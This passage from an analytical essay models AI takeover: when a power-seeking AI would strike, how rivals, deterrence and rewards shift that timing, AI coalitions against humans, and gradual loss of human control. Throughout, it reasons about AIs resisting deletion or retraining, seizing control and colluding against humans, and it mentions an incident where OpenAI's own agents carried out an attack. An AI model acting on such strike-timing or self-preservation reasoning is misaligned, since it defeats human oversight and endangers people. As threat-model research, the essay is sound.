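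This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the winner takes everything. AIs that could agree to divide the world, or to pursue a mixture of their goals, would have less to fear from one another. N might also grow very little if an AGI needed an enormous data centre.

### The best moment to strike

A small model, offered purely as an illustration, shows how an AI might choose its moment. If the AI waits for a time t, its chance of success is 1 − exp(−at), where a measures how quickly preparation pays off. Rivals pre-empt it at rate r, so the chance that none of them has done so by time t is exp(−rt). The AI's overall chance of winning is

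W(t) = exp(−rt) × (1 − exp(−at)).

Waiting lowers the first factor and raises the second. W is highest when (a + r) × exp(−at) = r, and the AI's chance of success at that moment is a/(a + r).

| Rate at which rivals pre-empt | Chance of success at the best moment | Chance of getting to strike | Strikes and wins | Strikes and fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = a/10 | 91% | 79% | 72% | 7% |
| r = a | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
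| r = 4a | 20% | 41% | 8% | 33% |
| r = 9a | 10% | 39% | 4% | 35% |

If a is 0.1 per month, the AI waits about seven months when r = a and just over two months when r = 4a. With no rivals or other threats, r is zero and the AI always gains by waiting a little longer. But r is also positive for a lone AI that expects humans to discover and retrain it, so it has the same reason to hurry.

The model omits any punishment for failure and any option for the AI to cooperate with humans. It also treats r as fixed, although the rivals are making the same calculation. If each AI moves earlier because it expects the others to, r rises and they all move earlier still.

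This spiral doesn't have to end in an immediate attack. Suppose two equally capable AIs can watch each other, and each can strike only once. If the first strike fails, the other AI can keep preparing until it is sure to win. When a strike has probability p of succeeding, the AI that goes first wins with probability p and its rival wins with probability 1 − p, so neither wants to go first until p reaches 50%. But suppose a failed strike would alert humans, so that the remaining AI could never have more than a 50% chance. An AI that lets its rival go first then wins with probability only (1 − p)/2, so each is willing to strike once p reaches 33%. Rivals that expect a human crackdown can therefore strike sooner.

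### More failed attempts

In the table, raising r from a to 4a cuts the AI's chance of winning from 25% to 8%, but raises the chance that it strikes and fails from 25% to 33%. A failed strike could still be a catastrophe, because an AI with a one in five chance of defeating all of humanity may well be able to kill ten million people in the attempt. More rivals can therefore make it less likely that any particular AI dominates the world, and more likely that one of them causes a disaster without gaining anything.

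The chance that *some* AI ends up dominating may fall much less. Suppose AIs strike one after another until one wins, and a failure doesn't stop the others from trying. Two AIs that each have a 50% chance produce a winner 75% of the time. Five AIs that each have a 20% chance still produce a winner 67% of the time, but the average number of failed strikes rises from 0.75 to about 2.7.

Those figures hold only if humans learn nothing from the failures. If each failure halves the next AI's chance of success, one of the two stronger AIs still succeeds 63% of the time, but one of the five weaker ones succeeds only 34% of the time. Failures by weak AIs are therefore especially useful as warnings, because they give people more chances to improve their defences before a strike succeeds. This is probably the best argument for preferring many hasty AIs to a few patient ones, but it depends on society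 still being able to learn after each attack. An attack that kills millions could instead cause the turbulence Sotala describes and make the next attempt easier.

An AI that wanted more time might also provoke a rival into a limited attack, hoping the warning would frighten people into slowing the development of new AIs while keeping the ones that seemed safe. This is speculative, but it is a reason to investigate what led up to an attack as well as which system carried it out.

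### Deterrence and its limits

Humans could try to deter an early strike by making failure costly. Suppose the AI gains b if it wins and loses c if it strikes and fails. If it loses nothing when a rival pre-empts it, it should now wait until its chance of success is

1 − [r/(a + r)] × [b/(b + c)].

With r = 4a and c = 4b, this comes to 84%, compared with 20% when there was no punishment.

But if being pre-empted is just as bad for the AI as a failed strike, the best moment to strike goes back to 20%, however large c is. The AI suffers the same loss unless it wins, so it maximises its chance of winning. An old model that expects a successor to erase it is in roughly this position. To deter it, humans would have to make obedience safer than a failed attack, for example by promising to preserve the old model and keeping the promise.

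Humans could also offer a reward for cooperation. With r = 4a and no punishment, the AI's plan gives it only an 8% chance of winning, so if it cares only about its average payoff, it would prefer a guaranteed reward worth a tenth of what it would gain by winning. With r = a/10, the reward would have to be worth more than 72% of that gain. Rivalry therefore makes AIs hastier but also willing to accept a smaller reward, provided that they trust humans to deliver it and to protect them from the other AIs.

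More rivals can also encourage defence, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue in *The Polarity Problem*, using models of AIs that attack one another. In their basic model, the leading AI succeeds if it can prepare an attack before its rival catches up and prepares a defence. If the attack takes 30 days to prepare, and the rival is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare its defence, the rival is ready on day 18 and the attack fails. Each extra rival is another opponent to defeat, which forces the attacker to divide its resources, and another possible attacker, which makes a defence more valuable. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has another reason for caution, because it could be attacked while preparing its own attack.

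Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein still expect an AI to attack in most cases if failure carries no substantial penalty. If a failed attack leaves the AI no worse off than holding back, any chance of success is enough reason to attack. They suggest that other AIs could impose such a penalty by refusing to trade with the attacker or by retaliating.

Their results differ from the early-strike model's largely because their AIs can defend themselves, whereas an AI in that model is safe only if it wins. If defence is easy, more rivals might lead mostly to better protection. But to defend itself against other AIs, an AI may need computers and freedoms that humans haven't given it. It could then break away from human control for purely defensive reasons, as Sotala argues.

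### Why rational rivals might still fight

Fighting is wasteful, so we might expect rivals to make a deal instead. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states so often fail to do this. If state A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose a tenth of what is at stake by fighting, both should prefer any settlement that gives A between 50% and 70% to war. To explain why war happens, we therefore need to know what stops the two sides from agreeing on one of these settlements, as well as what one side might gain by fighting.

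Fearon gives two main answers. One is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that it has reason to hide or misrepresent. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked immediately. The Japanese couldn't correct the Russians' mistake by explaining how they planned to win, because that might have ruined the plan. An AI with a secret way into a data centre would have the same difficulty, since humans would block it once they knew about it. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects this problem to be especially likely between AIs and humans, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure.

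The other answer is that the two sides may be unable to commit to a deal. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to an open gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Dealing with each other repeatedly doesn't help, because whoever gets shot can't retaliate later.

Peace between two states or two AIs can hold only if the advantage of striking first is no larger than the combined harm war would do to both sides. If an AI has a 75% chance of winning when it strikes first and a 25% chance when it strikes second, that harm must equal at least half the value of what is at stake for peace to hold. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself. European leaders in July 1914 thought striking first was a great advantage, but they had been at peace with the same weapons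 until then.

He considers preventive war, in which a declining power attacks while it is still strong, more common. Suppose two rivals dispute something worth 1 per period to whichever holds it. Each values the next period at 0.9 of the present one, so permanent control is worth 10. The declining rival has a 70% chance of winning a war now but only 30% from the next period on, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 2. Attacking now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most 1 in this period. After that, the other side will be stronger and will offer it only just enough to prevent a war, which is 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1, or 0.9 today. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.9. The other side would be willing to promise better terms to avoid being attacked, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger.

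In this argument, the declining side may strike simply because it dislikes the peace it will be forced to accept, even if it doesn't expect a future attack. For an AI awaiting replacement, that peace could mean deletion. Powell (2006) argues that preventive wars and Fearon's first-strike cases share the same basic mechanism. Humans could make such strikes less likely by slowing the shifts in power, so Goldstein proposes a cap on increases in AI capabilities. Humans may also be tempted to strike early. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to states and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them develops superintelligence.

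AIs might overcome the commitment problem if they can inspect one another and make conditional promises. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, by DiGiovanni and Clifton, extends earlier research on such promises to programs that have private information and can make disclosing it conditional too. But an AI would have to be sure that the code it inspects is the code its rival actually runs. Weak AIs, which are the most tempted to strike early, may be unable to check this.

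The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) adds that a conflict humans consider very harmful might not be harmful to the AIs fighting it. This weakens the case for expecting a deal, because Fearon's argument depends on the fighters themselves wanting to avoid the losses of war. An AI with safe backups might have little to lose from a war that destroyed several cities.

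### A conjecture about several AIs

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, starts with one AI that earns a reward of 1 in each period until humans shut it down. The chance of shutdown is s per period, and the AI values a reward in the next period at γ times the same reward now. It can seize control permanently for a one-off cost C. Doing so is worthwhile if

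C < γ/(1 − γ) − 1/[1 − γ(1 − s)].

With γ = 0.99 and s = 1%, the AI would give up as much as about 49 periods' worth of reward to be free of the risk. Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, so waiting doesn't improve the AI's chances. The AI should therefore strike immediately or never. He notes that the analysis would be more complicated if waiting did improve its chances, so his formal model doesn't cover the trade-off that Sotala's two AIs face.

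Saklakov conjectures that in a world with several AIs, every equilibrium will involve some conflict if even one AI would lose nothing by trying to seize power. Peace would then require every advanced AI to be strictly better off cooperating. He reasons that the first AI to attack could draw other AIs and humans into the conflict by forcing them to react. He leaves the analysis of several AIs to future work.

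The conjecture is more plausible for AIs that are almost certain to win than for weak ones. When a takeover can fail, punishment and a safe alternative can make attacking a bad choice for an AI that would attack if success were guaranteed. "Some conflict" could also mean only that humans shut down one AI before it acts, which is far from a war involving everyone. To prove anything stronger, Saklakov would have to specify what the other AIs would gain by joining the attacker, resisting it or staying out.

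## Opposing coalitions and the division of the gains

Whether anyone holds a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) depends on who would side with whom. A project twice as strong as each of its ten rivals could beat them one at a time, but any three of them together would be stronger than it is. Which coalitions form depends partly on how the winners would share the gains.

### A lead over the rest of the world

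Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a single project could get far enough ahead to overpower everyone else. His evidence is historical, though he stresses that he is not a historian. He thinks that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and newer ships surpassed the 1860 ones about a decade later. He guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the entire world of 1910. If AI speeds up history by a factor of ten to a hundred, a lead of between four months and three years would give as much advantage as a 30-year lead once did.

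These comparisons probably overstate the newcomer's chances, because an army also depends on the world around it. The industries of 1910 might not have been able to supply enough fuel and steel for the Germany of 1939, so its tanks could have run out of fuel before they had conquered much. The 30-year figure is also based on great powers. An AI company starts with a far smaller share of the world's resources and would presumably need a longer lead.

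Kokotajlo argues that a project could get this far ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. In his model, each project can publish an innovation or hoard it, and can use its own hoard plus everything public. As a made-up example, suppose 1,000 innovations are public, the leader has hoarded 100, and each of ten rivals has hoarded a different 50. Together the rivals have hoarded five times as many innovations as the leader, but each rival can use only 1,050, while the leader can use 1,100.

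Such a lead lasts only as long as the secrets are kept. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, since the people and institutions would be much the same as now. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. He recalls that England tried to keep its early industrial technology at home by law and failed, which he attributes to secrets leaking more easily from a whole economy than from a single project.

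A coalition could overturn the lead. If the ten rivals pool their secrets, they have 1,500 innovations against the leader's 1,100, and even three of them would have 1,150. But they have to keep the pool private, because if the shared innovations become public, the leader can use them too and is ahead again with 1,600. An alliance of ten projects also has many more people who might leak than the leader does. Kokotajlo thought such a coalition would be hard to organise, and added that a successful one would itself count as a project.

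He later found a more serious problem. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he says the original argument was wrong because it treated a lead in ideas as a lead in time. Suppose the rivals find 10 ideas a year and the leader is 30 ideas ahead, which is a three-year lead. If research becomes ten times faster, the rivals need less than four months to find those 30 ideas, and the leader would have to be 300 ahead to keep its three-year lead. It could get that far ahead if all its progress came from its own secret discoveries. But if most progress comes from public discoveries, which help everyone equally, its lead in time shrinks as research speeds up, when it was supposed to become decisive.

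This removes much of the support for his estimate of at least a 30% chance that one project could gain a DSA. He still thinks a company might do it if it did about 30% of the strategically relevant research from the start. He also thinks he and his critics may have been picturing different kinds of victory. A company wouldn't have to defeat the United States in a war if it could take over the government from inside, through lobbying and activism that AI had made much more effective.

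### Small forces with local allies

Kokotajlo's essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* describes three men who did something like this. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer an Aztec empire of several million people. He took the emperor hostage in his palace, lost the capital to an uprising, and escaped with heavy losses. He then allied with the Tlaxcalans, who had already been thinking of rebelling against the Aztecs. For the final assault in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so Spaniards were roughly 1% of the winning army.

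Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and a plague. He captured an emperor, then ruled through puppets and allied Inca generals. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had only about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons, but by 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. He too relied on local allies, whom he won by exploiting local conflicts.

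When Cortés landed, his Spanish soldiers alone gave him nothing like a decisive advantage. The advantage belonged to a coalition in which his allies supplied about 99% of the troops. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and subjugated them. So contributing most of a winning coalition's strength doesn't guarantee a large share of the gains. The allies had combined against the Aztecs, and once the Aztecs had fallen, no comparable power remained for them to join against Spain.

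Critics of the essay, including Matthew Barnett, questioned how much these cases show, arguing that disease was the main cause of the conquests. Smallpox killed an Inca emperor and his successor before Pizarro arrived, which led to the civil war he exploited, and Europeans didn't conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to Old World diseases, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo at first conceded that such conquests might need a time of chaos, then withdrew the concession after reading three long history books. He still held that view when he gave a talk on the subject, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. Disease played no part in Afonso's success, but he took ports rather than whole empires, so his case is weak evidence about the other two. The importance of allies doesn't depend on this dispute, since Cortés needed his with or without smallpox.

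Kokotajlo also notes how divided the conquistadors were. Cortés was acting illegally and had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and Pizarro fought a civil war against other conquistadors. Kokotajlo infers that AIs could conquer the world while competing fiercely with one another. He explains the conquistadors' success by saying they were presumably united in the ways that mattered. This is hard to test because we could say it of any group that won.

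For AI, he suggests imagining humans against other humans who have AI advisers, instead of humans against robots. If that side wins, the advisers might become the real rulers and use the people who obey them to put down everyone else. Human factions would then be in the position of the Tlaxcalans, supplying most of the strength for a victory that leaves them with very little.

### Whether several AIs are safer than one

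Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw a more hopeful lesson from coalitions in *The Polarity Problem*. If each AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values, as in their earlier example, a single superintelligence that defeats all the others has only that chance of being on our side. If many superintelligences survive, about a tenth of them will be, so humans will almost certainly have a minority of powerful advocates. Even if few AIs are aligned, humans might keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do in multilateral alliances.

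They hold this view tentatively because a long war between AIs could leave humans as civilian casualties. If such wars were likely enough, gambling on a single AI might be safer. They also warn against simply encouraging more AI projects, which might make a world of several AIs more likely but would also make it harder for humanity to refrain from building power-seeking AIs or to detect and disable them.

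Advocates are useful only if they can change the result. Suppose, for illustration, that humans have a weight of 10 and ten AIs have 9 each, for a total of 100, and that a coalition again needs more than 50 to win. If one of the AIs is aligned, it and the humans have 19 together. They can decide the outcome only when the other nine AIs are almost evenly divided. If the nine split five against four, they have 45 and 36, and whichever side the humans and their ally join wins. If the nine stay together, they have 81 and win alone, and if they split six against three, the six still win alone with 54.

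The comparison with small states has the same limit. Like the Iroquois between France and Britain, humans would have influence only while the stronger AI systems needed something from them, such as control of data centres or legal recognition.

Rivalry could also protect humans without any alliance. Wu (2022) argues in a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, that one AI might block another's attempt to exterminate humanity if it expected human extinction to benefit the other AI more than itself. This motive is plausible, but it gives the protecting AI no reason to care how the surviving humans live. The two AIs could also remove the motive by agreeing to share the benefits.

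### Whether the AIs would form a bloc

The opposite worry is that AIs would side with one another, like the two colonial powers in the earlier example that talk to each other far more than to the local tribe. In the comments on his review, Kokotajlo describes AI systems that decide it is time to defect from the existing order and form a new coalition "in which AIs call the shots instead of humans". He compares this to a coup or a revolution. The shrinking of technological leads does little to prevent it, because the AIs need a lead only over humans, not over one another.

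Some people doubt that a unified bloc of this kind would appear while humans are still in charge. One reason is that a single holder rarely has more than 80% of total wealth, company revenue or national power, even though all three are spread unevenly. This is decent evidence against a single dominant AI, but much weaker evidence against a coalition, which can add up many modest shares.

A better argument is that AIs' ability to coordinate should improve gradually. They can't yet merge into one agent at will, and if they got better at acting together, people would see power concentrating and could intervene. Differences in training and goals could also keep AIs from acting together, and a clever theory of decision-making wouldn't remove the practical difficulties of coordination, such as keeping everyone informed and getting them to act at the right time. Large human organisations waste a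 great deal of effort on these difficulties.

The sceptics expect early warnings that would give people time to respond. The Hugging Face incident was that kind of warning, but the attack was over before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Noticing a danger also doesn't guarantee that people will act on it, as decades of argument over climate change have shown.

The sceptics also argue that AIs would have little to gain from fighting humans. War would be destructive, humans who are easy to defeat aren't much of a threat, and legal rights could ease any grievances that AIs shared. However, weak humans could still be a threat if they could build new AIs with different goals. AIs might also accept a war that destroyed a large part of the world's economy if they expected to control everything afterwards.

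Together, these reasons make a perfect and permanent union of AIs seem unlikely for now. But an imperfect coalition could still disempower humans if it held together until it had won.

### Two AIs and a small human share

Suppose that in a smaller game two AIs, A and B, have a weight of 45 each and humans have 10. Taking control of a prize worth 1 requires a weight of more than 50. No player has that alone, but any two do, since A and B have 90 together and humans with either AI have 55. Whichever pair forms can divide the prize as it likes.

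The *Shapley–Shubik index* is a standard measure of power in such games. It imagines the players joining a coalition one at a time and asks how often each is *pivotal*, meaning that its arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. If every order of arrival is equally likely, player i's power is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!,

where n is the number of players, |S| is the number of members in coalition S, and the sum covers every coalition S that loses without i and wins with it. With three players there are six orders of arrival. The second to arrive is always pivotal, and each player comes second in two of the six, so A, B and the humans each have a power of one third. With less than a quarter of either AI's weight, humans are as powerful as either of them by this measure.

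The index offers humans little reassurance because it does not measure how likely each pair is to form. A and B can take half of the prize each and leave humans with nothing. If all three pairs were equally likely, humans would be on the winning side two times in three. If the AIs found it so much easier to deal with each other that they paired up 90% of the time, humans would be on the winning side one time in ten, even though their weight and index would be the same in both cases.

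Humans could try to break up the pair with a better offer. Game theorists call a division stable in this sense if it is in the *core*, which contains the divisions that no coalition can improve on for all its members. In this game, that means each pair must already be getting at least the whole prize:

x<sub>A</sub> + x<sub>B</sub> ≥ 1, x<sub>A</sub> + x<sub>H</sub> ≥ 1, x<sub>B</sub> + x<sub>H</sub> ≥ 1,

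where the x's are the shares of A, B and the humans. Adding the three conditions shows that the shares would have to total at least 1.5, and there is only 1 to divide. The core is empty, so some pair can always do better by dropping its current deal.

For instance, A and B agree to take half each. Humans then offer A 60% and keep 40%, which both A and the humans prefer. B would now get nothing, so it offers humans 50%, and they leave A. A then offers B 60%, and the bidding can go on forever. Humans aren't at any special disadvantage as long as they can make and receive offers as quickly as the AIs.

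The core of a game like this is empty unless at least one player belongs to every winning coalition, so a small change in strength can greatly change the players' bargaining positions. If humans had a strength of 50 and the two AIs had 25 each, the AIs could not win by themselves, so every winning coalition would have to include humans. The only division in the core would give humans everything, because the AIs would undercut each other to be the humans' partner. If humans slipped to 49 and the AIs had 25.5 each, the AIs could win together with 51, and the core would be empty.

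### When losing is permanent

The bidding can go on endlessly only if a player who is left out this time can make an offer next time. In a takeover, the winners might destroy the loser or take everything it could bargain with. An empty core may delay the takeover while the players look for better deals, but it doesn't help humans once some pair stops bargaining and acts.

When losses are permanent, each player also has to consider whether its ally could overpower it afterwards. Suppose A has 46 units of power, B has 44 and humans have 10, so that any two can still defeat the third. If A and B remove the humans, A can then overpower B by 46 to 44, so a far-sighted B would refuse to join A. But if B and the humans remove A, B can then overpower the humans by 44 to 10. The weaker member of each pair therefore has a reason not to eliminate the third player. Similarly, the Tlaxcalans, who helped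 the Spanish conquer the Aztec empire, might have been better off if the empire had only been weakened.

This protects humans only if B can see the danger and the AIs aren't exactly matched. With 45 each, neither could dominate the other after removing humans, so neither would need humans as a counterweight. Two evenly matched AIs could therefore be more dangerous to humans than two unequal ones, at least if each were confident that the balance would last. If A grew past 50, it would no longer need a partner.

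### What could hold the winners together

A and B could end the bidding by making a binding commitment. If they were unable to break their half-and-half deal, neither could accept a later offer of 60% from the humans. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that without such a commitment, AIs would face the commitment problem Fearon describes, although a stronger AI might keep its word if it gained enough from trade.

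Binding commitments could help humans if humans made them first. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a short forecast about states and advanced AI, describes a possible future in which the leading countries sign a treaty to prevent any country from conquering the rest, and AI systems that people can verify are obedient enforce it. In the three-player game, a similar treaty could secure humans a share of the gains even though A and B would each prefer a larger share for themselves. Humans would need to be able to check the enforcers, which may be harder for them than for other AIs.

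The AIs could also merge their goals by building a joint successor, which would leave no separate members for humans to bribe. Two agents with a joint advantage would then have become one agent with a unilateral DSA, even if the successor ran on many machines. Developers already merge models by combining their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but this isn't the same as reaching a fair compromise between two agents' goals.

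Dividing territory requires AI systems to place less trust in each other's minds. In "Flash economy", one of Andrew Critch's fast-moving stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, several AI systems become superintelligent within a few months. Groups of them agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into cone-shaped sectors to avoid conflict. Each system runs much of an industry, such as construction or electricity, and in effect tries to maximise its output. For the first year, people enjoy free housing, food and luxuries. By the second year, they depend on the machines, whose factories are too well defended for anyone to shut down. The systems eventually use up or destroy things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

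Dividing space into cones could help the systems avoid quarrels, because cones widen with distance from the Earth and every system can keep expanding outwards without entering another's sector. The border is also easier to check than another system's intentions. But the agreement prevents a war only if an attack across the border would fail or lose the attacker more than it gained. If one sector proved much richer, or if attacking became much easier than defending, the systems would be back in A and B's position, with the humans already gone.

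### When the winners fall out

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* argues that different groups are unlikely to hold a DSA at different times without one of them using it to entrench itself. A coalition complicates this because its members may all want to make their victory over humans permanent, but each also has a reason to entrench itself against the others. The paper describes one exception to entrenchment, in which a state that could dominate the world chooses to give up its advantage and share power with everyone.

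Suppose AI systems A and B disempower humans, and then their coalition breaks up. Whether they held a DSA depends on the definition. By Patell and Guest's standard of indefinite control, they didn't. By Bostrom's standard of world domination, they held one while they could act together, and nobody held one afterward. If a DSA is the ability to disempower all humans, they held one, provided humans don't regain power. The last definition seems the most useful here, because the breakup doesn't make the people who lost power any better off.

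When a coalition of AI systems breaks up, humans have a chance to recover only if they have kept some power and the former partners are closely matched. If A and B turn on each other with a weight of 45 each and humans still have 2, humans decide the war, because the side they join wins by 47 to 45. They could ask for a great deal in return, although they would have to trust the winner to deliver it. If A had 50 and B had 40, the same 2 points would not change the outcome.

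The conquest of Peru shows how badly such an opportunity can turn out. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, escaped and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he couldn't retake the capital. The Spaniards then fought one another while putting down further revolts, and by 1572 they had complete control of the old Inca empire.

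## Loss of control when no group holds an advantage

Each of Carlsmith's four types of decisive strategic advantage (DSA) describes what would happen if some set of AI systems sought power. One reader of his essay replied that humans may lose meaningful control before any AI or group of AIs has a DSA. On this view, the most likely near-term failure starts with rising AI capability selecting against human control, and a DSA comes later, if at all.

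People can lose control through competition between companies, even if no manager or AI wants that to happen. The process resembles natural selection among animals. Suppose some companies have a person approve every important decision and others leave the decisions to AI. If leaving them to AI is faster and cheaper, the companies that do so will take business from the others, and after some years AI systems will make most of the important decisions in the economy.

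The reader gives the example of a world where AI assistants do what their users ask and make research more than ten times faster. The reader had never heard a principled plan for controlling the assistants' combined effects. Such a process is especially worrying if people probably won't stop it once it starts, even when it is going badly, whether because they can't or because they choose not to. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single defining event.

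Perhaps no person or group yet has control that they could lose. Nobody controls the world economy, and no organisation can stop everyone from pursuing a given line of research. But people do have leverage, because almost nothing that companies and governments do would continue if enough people stopped doing it. AI could take that leverage away.

### Goals that are easy to measure

The first part of *What failure looks like* starts by distinguishing tasks that can be done by trial and error from tasks that can't. You can persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work. But you can't use this method to help him decide whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because you can't measure success in the short run. Machine learning is trial and error on a huge scale, so it makes people much better at reaching goals that they can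 measure quickly, and the gap between how well they can reach those goals and how well they can reach others widens.

Institutions then use AI to pursue proxies for what they care about. A police force that wants less crime has its systems reduce *reported* crime. This works for a while, but eventually the easiest way to improve the figures is to suppress complaints and hide failures. Companies pursue profit and end up manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors' shares keep rising in value, but when investors try to use their money to change something, their advisers only convince them that they have succeeded.

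People notice some of this and fix it with better measures and new restrictions. As the systems grow more complicated, the fixes become too hard for people to design, so AI takes over that job too and again works towards something easy to measure. This leads towards the world Christiano describes in his talk, where very few humans understand the most important fields.

The actors in this story are companies, public agencies, investors and the AI systems they use, and most of them do roughly what somebody asked for. Christiano gives no date after which recovery is impossible, and he thinks there may never be a moment when people agree that things have gone wrong. Most people get richer for a while, and informed people can reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems serve worse ends than shareholders or corrupt officials would. Any states that slow down quickly fall behind economically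 and militarily.

It is hard to find a set of AI systems that could have chosen this result. The system that hides crime reports and the one that flatters investors have different goals and no common plan. Christiano expects "millions of optimizers" to oppose any large attempt at repair, but each would do so to pursue its own simple goal.

Carl Shulman thought the way *What failure looks like* told its story misled readers into picturing a world where no robot armies seize control. A Vox article had described the first part as a story about human irrelevance. Shulman pointed out that every effective army would by then consist of robots. In a conflict with people, AI systems would have military force that even a united humanity couldn't overcome.

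A later online exchange was about what would make the loss of control permanent. One participant considered several possible causes, including people's dependence on AI and their loss of skills, and concluded that every plausible version relevant to AI alignment was a case of AI systems seeking power. Another participant agreed that misaligned power-seeking is the main way the problem becomes permanent. If that is right, bad measures might explain how people lose control but not why they can never regain it.

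### Production without people

Critch published four versions of his "Production Web" story in March 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Flash economy" is the fastest. The first and slowest begins with rival firms selling "management assistant" software, which analyzes a company's cash flow and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can do almost all of their work, and companies fall behind if they don't use it heavily.

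The most automated companies negotiate fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another. In time, a group of them in materials, property, construction and utilities, together with robotic manufacturers, can produce everything it needs without outside companies. This group is the production web. Its human workers leave with generous retirement packages, and the public gets plenty of cheap goods. The companies switch to digital currencies because waiting for banks wastes time, which leaves regulators without useful records. Courts are little help either, since competition law focuses on harm to consumers, who are doing very well. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or "merely appeasing" them.

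As in "Flash economy", people become sure of the danger only when they can no longer shut the companies down, and the story ends with human extinction.

Critch then changes who does what in the story, but the ending stays the same. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate themselves and keep up with the companies, and regulators demand detailed reports. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow them or fall behind. Governments could then shut the production web down only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

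He calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, one that tends to continue even if someone disturbs part of it, and regardless of who carries out each step. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. It may be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to keep one friend away.

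Competition to produce more drives the production web. Any company could refuse to automate, but another would take its place. The companies or the governments could have chosen a different future by acting together, so the outcome is as much a failure to agree as a failure of any machine. Critch thinks it is equally correct to blame the combined behaviour of many agents or the competitive pressure on them, though the two explanations suggest different remedies. Developers could give every AI system a strong aversion to pushing humans aside, or governments could reduce the pressure. He thinks both remedies are valuable and arguably necessary.

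Keeping people in the process may not prevent loss of control. In "Flash War", another of the stories, two countries both have a major strategic advantage (MSA), and neither wants to use it. Each sets up a system that detects attacks and automatically retaliates with full force. One system malfunctions and everyone dies. In a variant, human officers watch the alarms under public orders to retaliate, and the malfunction still kills everyone.

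### Whether well-aligned systems would prevent it

Christiano replied to Critch that the production web sounded like ordinary misalignment. He asked why a company would aim for maximum production if its AI systems were working for its shareholders, who presumably want to stay alive. An aligned AI chief executive would explain the danger to the board while there was still time. If food and oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as other systems worked to build factories. Competition may force companies to save and invest, but it doesn't determine what they eventually do with the proceeds. He therefore thought the problem would basically go away if each AI system were well aligned with the people it worked for.

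Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. In his scenario, the automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that its decisions are what the board wants. The board then notices that these meetings slow the company down and tells the system to act without them. The system may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards never reach an agreement.

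He also warned against treating a number very close to 1 as if it were 1. If each of a million decisions has a 99.99% chance of being acceptable, the chance that they all are acceptable is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. A bad decision needn't be a disaster if someone catches it in time, but the board has cancelled the meetings it used to catch bad decisions.

Much of the disagreement is about how much human oversight slows growth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an economy starts out evenly split between companies that check with people and companies that don't, and that the second group grows by 40% a year.

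| Yearly growth of companies that check with people | Their share of the economy after 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 39% | 48% | 46% |
| 20% | 18% | 4% |

Christiano expects preserving human values to be a very small disadvantage, even over cosmological time. Critch agrees about the long run, but thinks ignoring those values could give companies a much larger advantage early on, when they are racing one another, and that the careful companies might not survive this early period. In the bottom row, the careful companies still become six times as large in ten years. Their owners would feel richer every year and could easily miss that their influence was shrinking.

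Another commenter suggested that people with well-aligned AI systems could ask them to design new systems that cooperate better. This might work if people asked early enough, though the boards in Critch's example have already decided that they can't risk slowing down.

Christiano's objection seems right about the original story, in which the companies' true objectives come from opaque training and nobody chose them. It is weaker against the boardroom version, where the system obeys its board at every step. By the end of the exchange, Critch and Christiano held fairly close views. Critch said the problem was a failure to cooperate on alignment. Christiano pointed out that people in the story give up some alignment to gain speed, so reducing how much alignment slows them down would change how much of it they give up. They still disagreed about which kind of research would help most.

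### When institutions stop needing people

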